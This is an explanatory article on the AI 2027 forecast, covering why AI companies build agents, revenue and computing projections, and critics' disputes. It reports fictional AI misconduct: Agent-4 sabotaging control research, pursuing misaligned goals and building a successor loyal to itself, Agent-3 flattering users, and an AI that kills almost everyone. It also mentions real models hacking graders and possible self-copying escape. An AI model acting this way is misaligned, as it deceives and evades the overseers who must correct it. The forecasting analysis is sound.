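# AI 2027 and the commercial case for building AI agents

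## The AI 2027 scenario and why its companies build agents

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast, written as a story, of how artificial intelligence (AI) could develop between 2025 and 2030. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, as it builds increasingly autonomous systems, from Agent-0 to Agent-4. OpenBrain builds them because customers pay for them and because they speed up the research that produces better AI. By late 2027 the systems do most of that research, and the people in charge can no longer tell what goals the systems have. The scenario's course depends at least as much on its assumptions about companies' motives as on its dates.

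Five people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Thomas Larsen is a former safety researcher who founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean is a Harvard student who worked out the computing and security forecasts. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging; in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), he takes no credit for the forecast itself. Kokotajlo already had some standing as a forecaster because of a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It anticipated American export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, though it also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not come.

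*AI 2027*'s authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next, then threw the draft away and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of wargame) and comments from more than 100 people. On their website, they give their goal as "predictive accuracy" and say that the scenario is not a recommendation.

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Their median dates, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's had moved back to 2028, and Lifland recalls in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that his was about 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The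 authors have since changed their dates again. They are much more confident in the scenario up to the end of 2026 than in what follows, because the early part extends existing trends, while the later part depends on AI speeding up its own development. They think that process could go up to five times faster or slower than they depict.

### From instruction-followers to employees

AI 2027 begins with a change in what companies sell. The AI systems of 2024 followed specific instructions, such as turning bullet points into emails and simple requests into working code. This tool-like AI answers a question or does one bounded task when asked, and leaves decisions and actions to people. In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, AIs "function more like employees". A coding system takes an instruction over Slack and makes substantial changes to the code on its own, sometimes saving hours or even days.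 A research system spends half an hour searching the internet before it answers. An AI agent, in this sense, carries out multi-step tasks on its own and chooses its actions as it goes.

The boundary depends partly on how often a person checks. The first consumer agents in AI 2027 can order a burrito, but they ask before spending money, which most users want at first. Over the next few years, as the agents become more reliable, people start letting small purchases through without looking. The early agents bungle tasks, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Many companies find uses for them anyway, so in the scenario there is demand for delegated work before the agents work well.

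### Agent-0 to Agent-4

AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to represent whichever AI company is in the lead, which avoids singling out a real one. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. In late 2025, OpenBrain offers the public a model called Agent-0. AI 2027 describes the computing power behind Agent-0 and almost nothing else about it. Its role in the plot is mainly to be the product that competitors have to match.

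OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 at about the same time and aims it specifically at AI research. OpenBrain wants to beat both its US competitors and China, whose leading company AI 2027 calls DeepCent, and it can move faster if it automates more of its own research. According to a note in the scenario, Agent-1 is good at this work because OpenBrain deliberately focused on it, has large codebases to use as training data, and can easily get automatic feedback on code, since a program can often check whether code works. Easy feedback would draw almost any AI company towards coding agents, whatever it thought about automating research, which makes Agent-1 one of the easier parts of the scenario to accept.

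At first only OpenBrain's own staff use Agent-1. OpenBrain starts selling it in early 2026, after several competing models, including one that anyone can download, have matched or passed Agent-0. AI 2027 likens Agent-1 to a "scatterbrained employee". It solves well-specified coding problems quickly and is useful under careful management, but it is bad at even simple tasks that run long. Agent-1 sells well, but competitors close in again, and in late 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much and is easier to adapt to particular uses.

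OpenBrain stops selling its best model in January 2027, when it keeps Agent-2 for internal use. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, and every OpenBrain researcher now effectively manages a team of AIs. The official reason for withholding it is safety, since tests show that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there. AI 2027 puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision and gives two other reasons. OpenBrain wants to concentrate on internal research, and further training is still improving the model so much that the company sees no particular reason to release a product yet. In February, China steals Agent-2, which tightens the race and strengthens every later argument against slowing down.

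Agent-3 follows in March. It is a superhuman coder, meaning it can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at once and plans to keep the model in-house for the foreseeable future. By July, though, the trailing US companies have released systems that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, a smaller version that costs a tenth as much and still outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee.

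Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed. Nobody outside OpenBrain can buy it. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research into how to control it, and asks to shelve it and go back to Agent-3. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so Agent-4 stays in use. A whistleblower goes to the press, the government takes seats on a joint oversight committee, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 an AI descended from the two kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from a more transparent design,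 and a very small group of humans stays in control.

### When revenue and research speed conflict

Until the end of 2026 the two motives rarely conflict. A model that writes good code appeals to paying programmers and to OpenBrain's own researchers, so one training effort serves both. The motives diverge in January 2027, once the best model is worth more to OpenBrain as a researcher than as a product, and OpenBrain puts research speed first for the rest of that year. Customers never get Agent-2, the full Agent-3 or Agent-4. They do get Agent-3-mini, which, according to a note by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain designs to run efficiently so that serving the public does not hold up internal work.

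Sales still matter to OpenBrain when competitors catch up, and that is when it puts Agent-1, Agent-1-mini and Agent-3-mini on sale. It behaves like a company that does only what it must to defend its place in the market and uses its best systems for research.

Safety explains the pattern less well. OpenBrain holds Agent-2 back as too dangerous, yet six months later it releases Agent-3-mini only a week after giving it to outside testers. Their preliminary results suggest that a modified copy could guide amateurs to a bioweapon. In OpenBrain's defence, the model strongly resists misuse as long as it stays on the company's servers. But AI 2027 is openly sceptical of the company's reasons. It notes that safety researchers had for years called automated AI research the most important dangerous capability, because it would make it harder for people to keep up with what was happening. OpenBrain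 uses that warning as a reason to tell the public less.

AI 2027 mostly assumes rather than argues that OpenBrain's leaders put winning the race first. The story also depends on OpenBrain having a comfortable lead. Lifland told AXRP that closer competition would probably shrink the gap between what a company has internally and what it sells, which is one reason to doubt that a real company would withhold its best model for long. As he remembers it, the scenario gave one company a clear lead because OpenAI seemed to have one when the writing began in early 2024. He now thinks a close race is more likely.

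### What research speed is worth

AI 2027 measures the payoff from using agents in research with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so it is lower than one might expect. The 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder raise it only to 4, because faster coding does not supply more chips for experiments or better judgement about which ones to run.

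Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, by the authors' reckoning. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate however good the agents are. Take the multiplier of 10 that OpenBrain reaches in June 2027. In the time that ordinary research would have delivered one unit of progress, half from each source, the algorithmic half now delivers 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the computing half still delivers 0.5. The total is 5.5, which the authors round to about five. The same sum gives the other stages:

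| Date in the story | System | Progress multiplier | Speed-up of total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further work | 10 | 5.5 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 |

A multiplier describes relative speed, and a high one implies an absolute speed that cannot last. Suppose that with human researchers the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. But if human research would have run into hard limits after five to ten years, the AIs would reach them after 18 to 37 days. Lifland concedes that the original timelines forecast, published alongside the story, wrongly treated a multiplier of 2 as doubling the speed of software progress, without allowing for discoveries becoming harder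 to find. This made its predicted dates earlier.

The multiplier also makes a lead more valuable. In August 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. At 25, two months of work equals about four years of algorithmic research at the human pace, so OpenBrain's leaders would see even a two-month pause as giving up roughly that much research.

### From incentives to misaligned goals

OpenBrain tries to make its agents behave. It writes a Spec, a document of goals and rules, and trains each model to follow it. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account of Agent-3, this works at first. The model is harmless when it has only learned to predict text, and further training gives it the character of a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. The problems begin with the training that turns the chatbot into an agent, which is also what makes it worth selling and using for research.

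That training rewards success at long, difficult tasks and weakens rules that get in the way. The model may come to define honesty so loosely that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. Or it may give helpfulness more weight than honesty, and treat lying as justified when a task seems to need it. Some aims, such as gathering resources or impressing people, start out as means to an end but are useful so often that the model ends up pursuing them for their own sake.

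A small part of Agent-3's training rewards honesty, but it works only where someone can check the answer. Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning problems, where researchers can tell true answers from false ones. On vaguer questions it tells people what they want to hear, because the training can't separate honest claims from ones that only look honest, so it rewards both.

Agent-4 goes through much more of this training and ends up misaligned, with goals that differ from those in the Spec. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive who wants to make a profit and complies with regulations only as far as he must.

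This is the most speculative step in the argument. Lifland told AXRP that the team had no forecast of alignment comparable to its forecast of how fast capabilities would grow, and that misalignment was the authors' median view when they started. He recalled thinking that the particular goals they chose for Agent-4 were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. The milder claim that rewarding results can teach a model to game the test had better evidence. OpenAI researchers had reported that models in one of the company's frontier training runs hacked the grading system to get higher scores, and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning.

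In April 2027, OpenBrain's managers think their current methods seem to work well enough despite the warning signs, so they leave it to doubters to prove otherwise. AI 2027 attributes the staff's failure to align Agent-3 to the difficulty of telling success from failure and to decision-makers' reluctance to sacrifice enough performance for safety. The slowdown ending shows how much performance is at stake. Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason in long lists of numbers that people cannot read, so OpenBrain builds a replacement, Safer-1, that has to think in English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, whereas Agent-4 could speed it up 70-fold.

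## The revenue and computing forecasts behind the story

OpenBrain can keep its best systems for research only if it has another way to pay for the chips. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) estimates the leading company's revenue, its spending on computing power and how it divides that power between customers and research. He measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, the standard advanced AI chip of 2024.

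### Revenue and costs

Dean starts from OpenAI's revenue, which was about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024. He assumes growth slows a little each year, from fourfold to roughly threefold, and projects revenue of $140 billion in 2027.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1B | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Computing costs | $1.8B | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |

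Two years of one company's sales are weak evidence of a trend. Dean expects the growth to last because he thinks agents will bring in customers who pay far more than chatbot subscribers. He has in mind a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a business can give work to much as it would a new employee working from home. Corporate customers therefore supply a growing share of the revenue in the forecast.

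Computing costs grow more slowly than revenue. Dean expects the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4 times a year, while each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, so spending grows about 2.4 times a year (3.4 ÷ 1.4). On these figures, the company spends more on computing than it earns in 2024 and 2025, earns slightly more than it spends in 2026, and has $40 billion left over in 2027.

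In the scenario itself, Kokotajlo and colleagues give OpenBrain a lower revenue of $35 billion in 2026, against the same $40 billion of computing costs, so investors have to cover the difference for another year. The lower figure fits better with Dean's forecast in the supplement that annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) will reach $50 billion by the end of 2026. A company that triples its sales every year takes in about 60% of its December annualised revenue over the whole year, which here would be about $30 billion.

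### From customers to experiments

Dean expects the world's stock of AI computing to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents, and the leading company's share to rise from about 5% to between 15% and 20%. The company would go from an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. Multiplying those totals by Dean's percentages gives the amounts below. The 2027 column assumes that OpenBrain is still racing.

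| Use | Share, 2024 | Share, late 2027 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, late 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External deployment | 33% | 13% | 82,500 | 1,950,000 | 24-fold |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% | 10,000 | 5,250,000 | 525-fold |
| Running AIs for research | 1% | 6% | 2,500 | 900,000 | 360-fold |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% | 50,000 | 3,300,000 | 66-fold |
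| Training runs | 40% | 20% | 100,000 | 3,000,000 | 30-fold |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 4% | 5,000 | 600,000 | 120-fold |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 250,000 | 15,000,000 | 60-fold |

In the forecast, external deployment, which means running models for customers, grows 24-fold even though its share of the company's computing falls by more than half. Of the 14.75 million H100-equivalents that the company adds, fewer than 1.9 million go to serving customers and more than 5.2 million go to experiments, in which researchers test new designs and training methods.

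Dean allocates a surprisingly small share of computing power, 6%, to running the AI researchers, because more of them would have too few chips to test their ideas. The same shortage limits Agent-3's progress multiplier.

In the forecast, the company's revenue grows until it can pay for research without investors' money. In 2024, customers paid $4 billion and cost about $2 billion to serve. The remainder covered only half of the company's other computing, and investors paid for the rest. In 2027, customers pay $140 billion and use about a sixth of the computing power, so serving them costs about $17 billion if every chip costs the same to run. The remaining revenue covers the other $83 billion of computing, nearly all of it for research and training, and leaves $40 billion for salaries and everything else.

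Most of the shift towards research happens in 2027. External deployment still takes 28% of computing in 2026, then drops to 20% in the first quarter of 2027, just as OpenBrain stops selling its best model. According to Dean, the company delays releases because the new models are so useful for its own research. The percentages therefore reflect the story's assumption about the company's priorities and aren't evidence for it.

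Alignment research's share of the computing used for internal work (generating data, running experiments and running AI researchers) falls from 5% in 2024 to 3% in late 2027, though it spikes in the slowdown ending. Because internal work grows so much, alignment's computing still rises about 90-fold, from roughly 3,000 H100-equivalents to 280,000, and its share of the company's total computing rises from 1.25% to 1.9%. Computing for research into making the systems more capable grows about 150-fold over the same period.

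### How firm the figures are

Dean calls the section on computing use "a best guess not an informed forecast". His estimates of how many chips the world will make, and who will have them, draw on public information and are largely independent of the story. The sections on usage and finances depend much more on AI improving as fast as it does in AI 2027. Their figures also differ in places. The usage section puts spending on computing at $30 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027, while the financial section puts it at $40 billion and $100 billion.

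Even the 2024 percentages are an outsider's estimates. Dean checked his figure for external deployment, 33%, against a tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating 100 billion words a day. The figure is also close to one derived from press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on running models and $1 billion on research computing spread over several years, so running models made up 31% of the total.

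The starting figure for experiments looks less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, training data and other research. Dean assigns 40% of all computing to training runs and 4% to experiments. His categories differ from Epoch AI's, and a training run that never led to a product could count as either, but 4% may well be too low. If experiments had taken 20% in 2024, their computing would grow 105-fold by late 2027 instead of 525-fold, which is still more than four times the growth in external deployment.

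### FutureSearch's route to $100 billion

Dean points to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* for an account of who would pay this money. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of AI 2027, asked how OpenAI could get from about $7 billion of annualised revenue in early 2025 to $100 billion by mid-2027.

Precedent gives some support to forecasts of very fast revenue growth. In Gradient Flow's interview *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, listed how long earlier companies took to grow from $1 billion in revenue to $100 billion: 28 years for Microsoft, 18 for Amazon, 14 for Google, 11 for Facebook and 6 for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. FutureSearch finds that the record time falls by about 40% per decade, so an AI company that took four years would be the fastest ever and still be on trend. But FutureSearch picked these companies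 because they grew fastest, so their growth shows only that such a pace might be possible. Schwarz thought that matching it would take monopolistic dominance.

Most of the forecast growth comes from agents. In FutureSearch's breakdown, consumer subscriptions grow from $3.8 billion to $14.5 billion, and sales of AI assistants to businesses grow from $2.3 billion to $17.4 billion. Revenue from agents grows 125-fold, from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion, and ends up as two-thirds of the total. (The three lines add up to $94.5 billion, a little less than FutureSearch's overall forecast of $99 billion.) The agents do five kinds of work: personal assistance, customer service, office work such as analysis and report-writing, software engineering, and research and development.

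FutureSearch expects so much revenue from agents because businesses would compare their price with a salary. OpenAI had talked about charging $2,000 a month for a basic agent, $10,000 for a software developer agent and $20,000 for a PhD-level research agent. Revenue of $62.6 billion a year would require about 2.6 million agents at $2,000 a month, or about 260,000 at $20,000.

Schwarz saw no other product that could grow this much. Chatbot subscriptions compete with good free alternatives, and businesses that pay to use a model in their own software can switch suppliers almost immediately, which pushes prices down. If he is right, an AI company that wants revenue on this scale has to sell agents, whatever it thinks about automating its own research.

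The $100 billion scenario is weaker evidence that the revenue will actually arrive, because FutureSearch took that figure as the target and worked backwards to a mix of products that could reach it. In an ordinary forecast made in May 2025, published as *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), FutureSearch expected $39 billion of annualised revenue by mid-2027, with an 80% chance of a figure between $11 billion and $70 billion. It therefore thought OpenAI would probably fall short of $100 billion. It expected only $3.7 billion of the $39 billion to come from agents, mostly assistants at $200 a month, and none from AI software engineers or researchers.

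The route also falls short of Dean's figure of $140 billion. When revenue triples every year, the annualised rate at midsummer is close to the total for the whole year, so a rate of $100 billion in mid-2027 implies revenue of about $105 billion for the year.

### The dispute over $140 billion

*Comments on “AI 2027”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the revenue forecast implausible. OpenAI, which does not tend to understate its prospects, did not expect its revenue to pass $125 billion until 2029. FutureSearch had also put OpenAI's paying subscribers at 27 million in April 2025, when the real number was 20 million. The forecast seemed to assume that one company would dominate the market for agents as OpenAI dominated consumer subscriptions, though OpenAI had no great technical lead and businesses buy software differently from consumers. The post added that agents acting independently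 might not be well enough aligned to sell, which would remove the largest source of revenue.

Dean, who posts there as romeo, replied that the forecast was for OpenBrain, meaning whichever company is doing best, not necessarily OpenAI. The highest revenue among several companies will usually beat a forecast for any one of them. This is a fair point, though Dean had based his projection on OpenAI's revenue alone. He also said the figure assumed the capabilities in the scenario, and that with agents that good, $140 billion might even be conservative. If the critic only meant that it was a poor median forecast all things considered, Dean wrote, "then I think we all agree!"

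The critic assumed the scenario's capabilities but expected them to turn into revenue more slowly. OpenBrain leads its rivals by a few months, and a large sale to a business can take longer than that to close. The people who approve such purchases often don't use the software and have trouble judging it, so a better agent may not win the contract. Dean did not quite agree, and thought OpenBrain didn't need a monopoly and could turn its lead into a large share of the market. Neither had much evidence, because nobody had yet sold agents like these.

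The critic also doubted that anyone would pay for the research. If one company's research spending kept growing 2.6-fold a year from $4 billion in 2024, it would reach $183 billion in 2028, more than the $155 billion venture capitalists put into enterprise software worldwide in 2024. The critic thought investors wanted profits and mostly did not believe in AGI, so a company that came close to AGI while losing money would not attract more investors. Another commenter answered that AI companies lose money mainly because of research, which they could cut if progress slowed. The critic replied that such a cut would prove the forecast wrong.

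Much of this depends on the cost of serving customers. Dean forecasts that it will fall from about half of revenue in 2024 to an eighth in 2027. The critic estimated it at 75% of revenue for most AI companies and expected competition to make them pass savings on to customers through lower prices. On $140 billion of revenue, Dean's ratio leaves about $123 billion for research and everything else, while the critic's leaves $35 billion. That is less than half of the $83 billion that the company in Dean's forecast spends on its other computing. With the critic's margins, OpenBrain could still want to put research first, but it would need investors to pay for most of it.

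Forecasts of OpenAI's revenue have since moved towards Dean's. The company's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, according to AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Late that year, Altman said OpenAI could pass $100 billion in 2027, two years earlier than the company's internal documents had once projected, The Daily Upside reported. A forecast on FutureSearch's site, made after OpenAI's strong third quarter of 2026, puts annualised revenue at roughly $95 billion by late June 2027, well over twice what FutureSearch had expected in May 2025.

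## Disputes over what AI companies would choose to build and sell

A company with $40 billion left after paying for its chips could spend it on automating research or on winning more customers. FutureSearch, which helped write the timelines forecast behind AI 2027, doubted that most AI companies would put research first.

### Sales before research

Under the heading "Commercial Success May Trump the Race to AGI", FutureSearch objected that the AI 2027 scenario needs at least one leading company to devote most of its resources to AI for its own internal use. It said that OpenAI, the most likely model for the scenario's fictional company OpenBrain, had so far talked more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI. Schwarz quoted the passage in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025).

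By October 2025, Schwarz thought only Anthropic was focusing heavily on speeding up its own research. It was building coding agents and using one, Claude Code, extensively in-house. OpenAI had moved towards consumers with its Sora app and shopping features, Meta and xAI were making AI companions, and Google DeepMind was doing much the same as before. Schwarz didn't find Anthropic or Google convincing as OpenBrain either, because he expected Anthropic's safety policy to make it slow down at certain levels of risk and thought Google was too large, slow and regulated. He called all this "light" evidence for a slower takeoff.

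One of Schwarz's examples counts against his argument. He thought OpenAI had built its coding agent, Codex, to compete with Claude Code, but an agent built to win customers can also write code for the company's researchers. In FutureSearch's own route to $100 billion of revenue, about two-thirds came from agents, so a company that put sales first would probably still build them.

FutureSearch's forecast also suggests that commercial distraction was a fairly small part of its disagreement with the other forecasters. They all started from an AI that can do coding tasks of about eight hours in a controlled setting, and estimated how long it would take to get from there to a superhuman coder. Schwarz gave these figures, in months:

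| Remaining obstacle | AI Futures | FutureSearch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making large changes to large codebases | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Working from vague instructions, without ready-made tests | 4.5 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.5 | 13.5 | 7 |
| Unforeseen problems, such as coordinating many agents | 4.3 | 14.7 | 10.4 |
| Total | 18.3 | 57.5 | 39.2 |

Adding up separate estimates like this is only approximate, but the technical obstacles account for more than three years of difference. Three factors outside the model, including the possibility that companies might not fully prioritise superhuman coders, delayed FutureSearch's median by about another year, though the two medians Schwarz gives, January 2032 and November 2033, are 22 months apart. Even if companies' other priorities explained that whole delay, they would have a smaller effect than the technical obstacles.

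That comparison covers only the time until a superhuman coder arrives. FutureSearch's commercial objection applies at least as much to the period after that, when OpenBrain gives its best systems to its researchers and leaves customers with weaker ones. Nobody quantified the objection for that later period. FutureSearch has since become less sure of it. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Schwarz moved his date from 2032 to 2031 and questioned whether commercial distractions would slow development much.

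### A story that suits investors

In an August 2025 essay, the blogger SE Gyges accepted that OpenAI would like to follow OpenBrain's path, but took this as a reason to distrust AI 2027, calling the scenario a version of OpenAI's pitch to investors. OpenAI had earned $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion and was trying to raise $40 billion. Competition kept it from raising prices much, and it would fall behind if it cut research. Gyges concluded that spending on this scale made sense only if future research led to products far more profitable than the existing ones, as happens in AI 2027.

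Gyges argued that Kokotajlo had spent years among people who had every reason to collect evidence that OpenAI's technology would be valuable, and no reason to look hard for evidence that it wouldn't. Gyges did not think anyone had been paid to write AI 2027, and Kokotajlo's public refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement makes him an unlikely propagandist. But Gyges thought the influence of those years showed in the scenario's assumptions. AI 2027 assumes that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, measure something useful, that scores will keep rising at the same rate, and that a model that gets top marks will speed up research. OpenAI would prefer all three to be true, while Gyges would answer "maybe" to each.

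The authors partly anticipated this criticism in a footnote to the scenario, where they wrote that they were not trying to make their prediction come true and that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". This answers a charge of promotion better than it answers Gyges, who was talking about a bias the authors might not notice. A commenter who had known Kokotajlo for years replied more directly that Kokotajlo held broadly similar views before he joined OpenAI. Gyges accepted that Kokotajlo had long expected AI to improve itself, but doubted that he had already pictured such a specific route, through a company so like OpenAI.

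Having a motive to tell a story doesn't make the story true or false. OpenAI would want investors to believe in automated research whether or not it was coming, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence either way. Its motive is a reason to check the assumptions more carefully. S.K., a LessWrong user who reposted the essay with comments, did so using only arguments that would hold no matter who had written the scenario.

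Gyges offered to bet any amount that coding assistants would not make OpenAI's algorithmic progress 50% faster than its competitors' in early 2026. S.K. pointed out that the progress multiplier in AI 2027 compares OpenBrain with itself without AI help, not with its competitors. Gyges admitted the mistake but still doubted the 50% figure. The distinction matters for incentives because if every company gets the same boost, none gains a lead, but any company that gives it up falls behind.

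If Gyges is right about OpenAI's finances, those finances support the scenario's account of what companies want. A company that can repay its investors only by automating valuable work has a very strong reason to try, and that reason gets stronger as its finances get worse. Gyges's case against AI 2027 therefore has to rest on the claim that the attempt would fail.

Gyges argued that the AIs of 2025 needed much more supervision than any employee. Companies aim at benchmarks, so scores can rise without the product becoming much more useful. Writing code also seldom holds up research, because the hard part is deciding what to do. *Comments on “AI 2027”*, the post that disputed the $140 billion revenue forecast, similarly suggests that a model that passes measurable tests may still have trouble with intuitive leaps and judgements that depend on context. Defenders of the scenario replied that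 benchmarks were the best evidence available. Gyges compared relying on them to looking for lost keys only under the streetlight.

AI 2027 partly allows for the limits of coding, since 200,000 superhuman coders only quadruple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Gyges found even the later figures odd, and asked why so many superhuman researchers could not get around a shortage of chips. S.K. replied that if a company went from 5,000 researchers (an invented number) to 300,000 with the same chips, each would have a sixtieth as much computing power, and most would have to test their ideas on very small models. This is a good reason to expect slower research, but it doesn't show that AI 2027's specific speeds are right.

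### Holding back the best model

In AI 2027, OpenBrain stops selling its best model in January 2027 and still keeps its lead. Gyges thought a real company's willingness to do this would depend on how much cash it had. On this view, Google had enough to keep a greatly improved model to itself and wouldn't need to sell one it considered dangerous, but OpenAI didn't have such reserves.

In the discussion under the essay, a defender of AI 2027 took this to mean that OpenBrain would sell its strongest systems, and said that much of the disagreement depended on whether it would. If the public could use the full versions of Agent-1 to Agent-4, the systems would disrupt jobs and draw the government's attention sooner. Gyges had not considered the question before and was not sure that OpenBrain would need to sell them, and thought the cheaper versions were risky enough. Outsiders can train a close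 copy of a model by sampling enough of its answers, and a small model trained with the help of a large one may pick up abilities that the company meant to withhold. Gyges argued that if the large model could help someone make a bioweapon, the company should isolate it completely, and so could not use it to develop a cheaper model for sale.

This is a strong argument about what a careful company should do, but a weaker prediction of what OpenBrain would do, since OpenBrain sells Agent-3-mini despite a very similar warning. A rival that copied Agent-3-mini from its answers would still lack Agent-3.

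Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, wrote in his response to AI 2027 that it was "very wrong" to depict one front-runner with rivals at least three months behind, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others were "largely within spitting distance of each other". AI 2027 projected that the gap would widen because the company with the best AI could use it to build the next one. Harms expected ideas to keep leaking between companies, since researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and some companies may be spying on others. OpenAI had already lost a clear lead.

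One of the scenario's authors replied that their wargames do include several companies, and that he too now saw the race as closer. He still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess. If the race was close because OpenAI had faltered, he expected one company to lead by a couple of months again within a few years, through "regression to the mean".

That assumes the industry normally has a clear leader. Lifland gave a reason to doubt this on AXRP. He said OpenAI led early on mostly because it started using much more computing power before anyone else did, and the authors should have been able to guess that the race would be close once computing power was spread across several companies. But he also suspected that small leads would matter more as AI became more capable. Two months is a long time if AI is improving very fast, and a company with better AI gets more out of each chip, so it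 might be able to buy chips from its rivals.

Harms's objection most weakens the part of the story where OpenBrain keeps customers waiting, since those customers could go to a rival only a few weeks behind. A company may still withhold its best model for a while, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it restricted its Mythos model to about 40 organisations. Companies in a close race would have as much reason to build agents as OpenBrain does in the scenario, and probably more reason not to pause. Lifland pointed out that American companies would then be racing each other as well as China, with little trust between them.

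### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think customers will take much longer to put AI to use than AI 2027 suggests. They published their essay on AI as a "normal technology" in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027, so it was not a reply. A later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, compares the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet and to spread as gradually, because organisations need time to build new workflows and find out what they can rely on. They also doubt that AI can become generally capable inside a laboratory, because they think it would need to learn from real-world use, which limits how fast it can improve.

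The scenario's team replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that they expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that their opponents' estimates of its limits would no longer matter. The position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that self-improvement would get that far.

Later in 2025, both sides wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together. The article grew out of a two-day workshop that looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to the participants' surprise, found none. It uses "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Until strong AGI arrived, they agreed, AI would "mostly function as a tool" and would not work alone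 for long periods. They also expected that automating one part of AI research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so research would speed up, but not dramatically.

AI 2027 depicts AIs that begin to work like employees in 2025, so the AI 2027 team made a considerable concession in agreeing that AI would be a normal technology, and mostly a tool, until strong AGI arrives. They added in a footnote that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before then. They thought strong AGI was possible in 2027 but expected it later, with median estimates at the time of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The description of AI as mostly a tool soon became dated. By April 2026, FutureSearch reported, the AI model Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities on its own.

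The two sides also agreed that AI might remain unreliable at simple tasks. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, people still could not trust an AI to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They expected AI to be useful sooner where a person can reasonably check the work, so companies would find it easier to sell a coding agent than a general assistant.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with AI 2027 about what the companies want. The joint article describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "explicitly planning to automate their own jobs as fast as possible". They disagree about what would happen if the companies tried. AI 2027 predicts rapid gains, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data or some other obstacle to hold progress back.

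Slow adoption would reduce the revenue that pays for research, making Dean's $140 billion harder to reach. But it would also make internal use more attractive by comparison, since an AI company can use a new model on its own code without waiting for a hospital or a bank to approve it.

### Whether research needs agents

Automating research might not require agents. The main arguments about this predate AI 2027, but they are relevant to whether OpenBrain could have achieved the same research speedup with tool-like AI.

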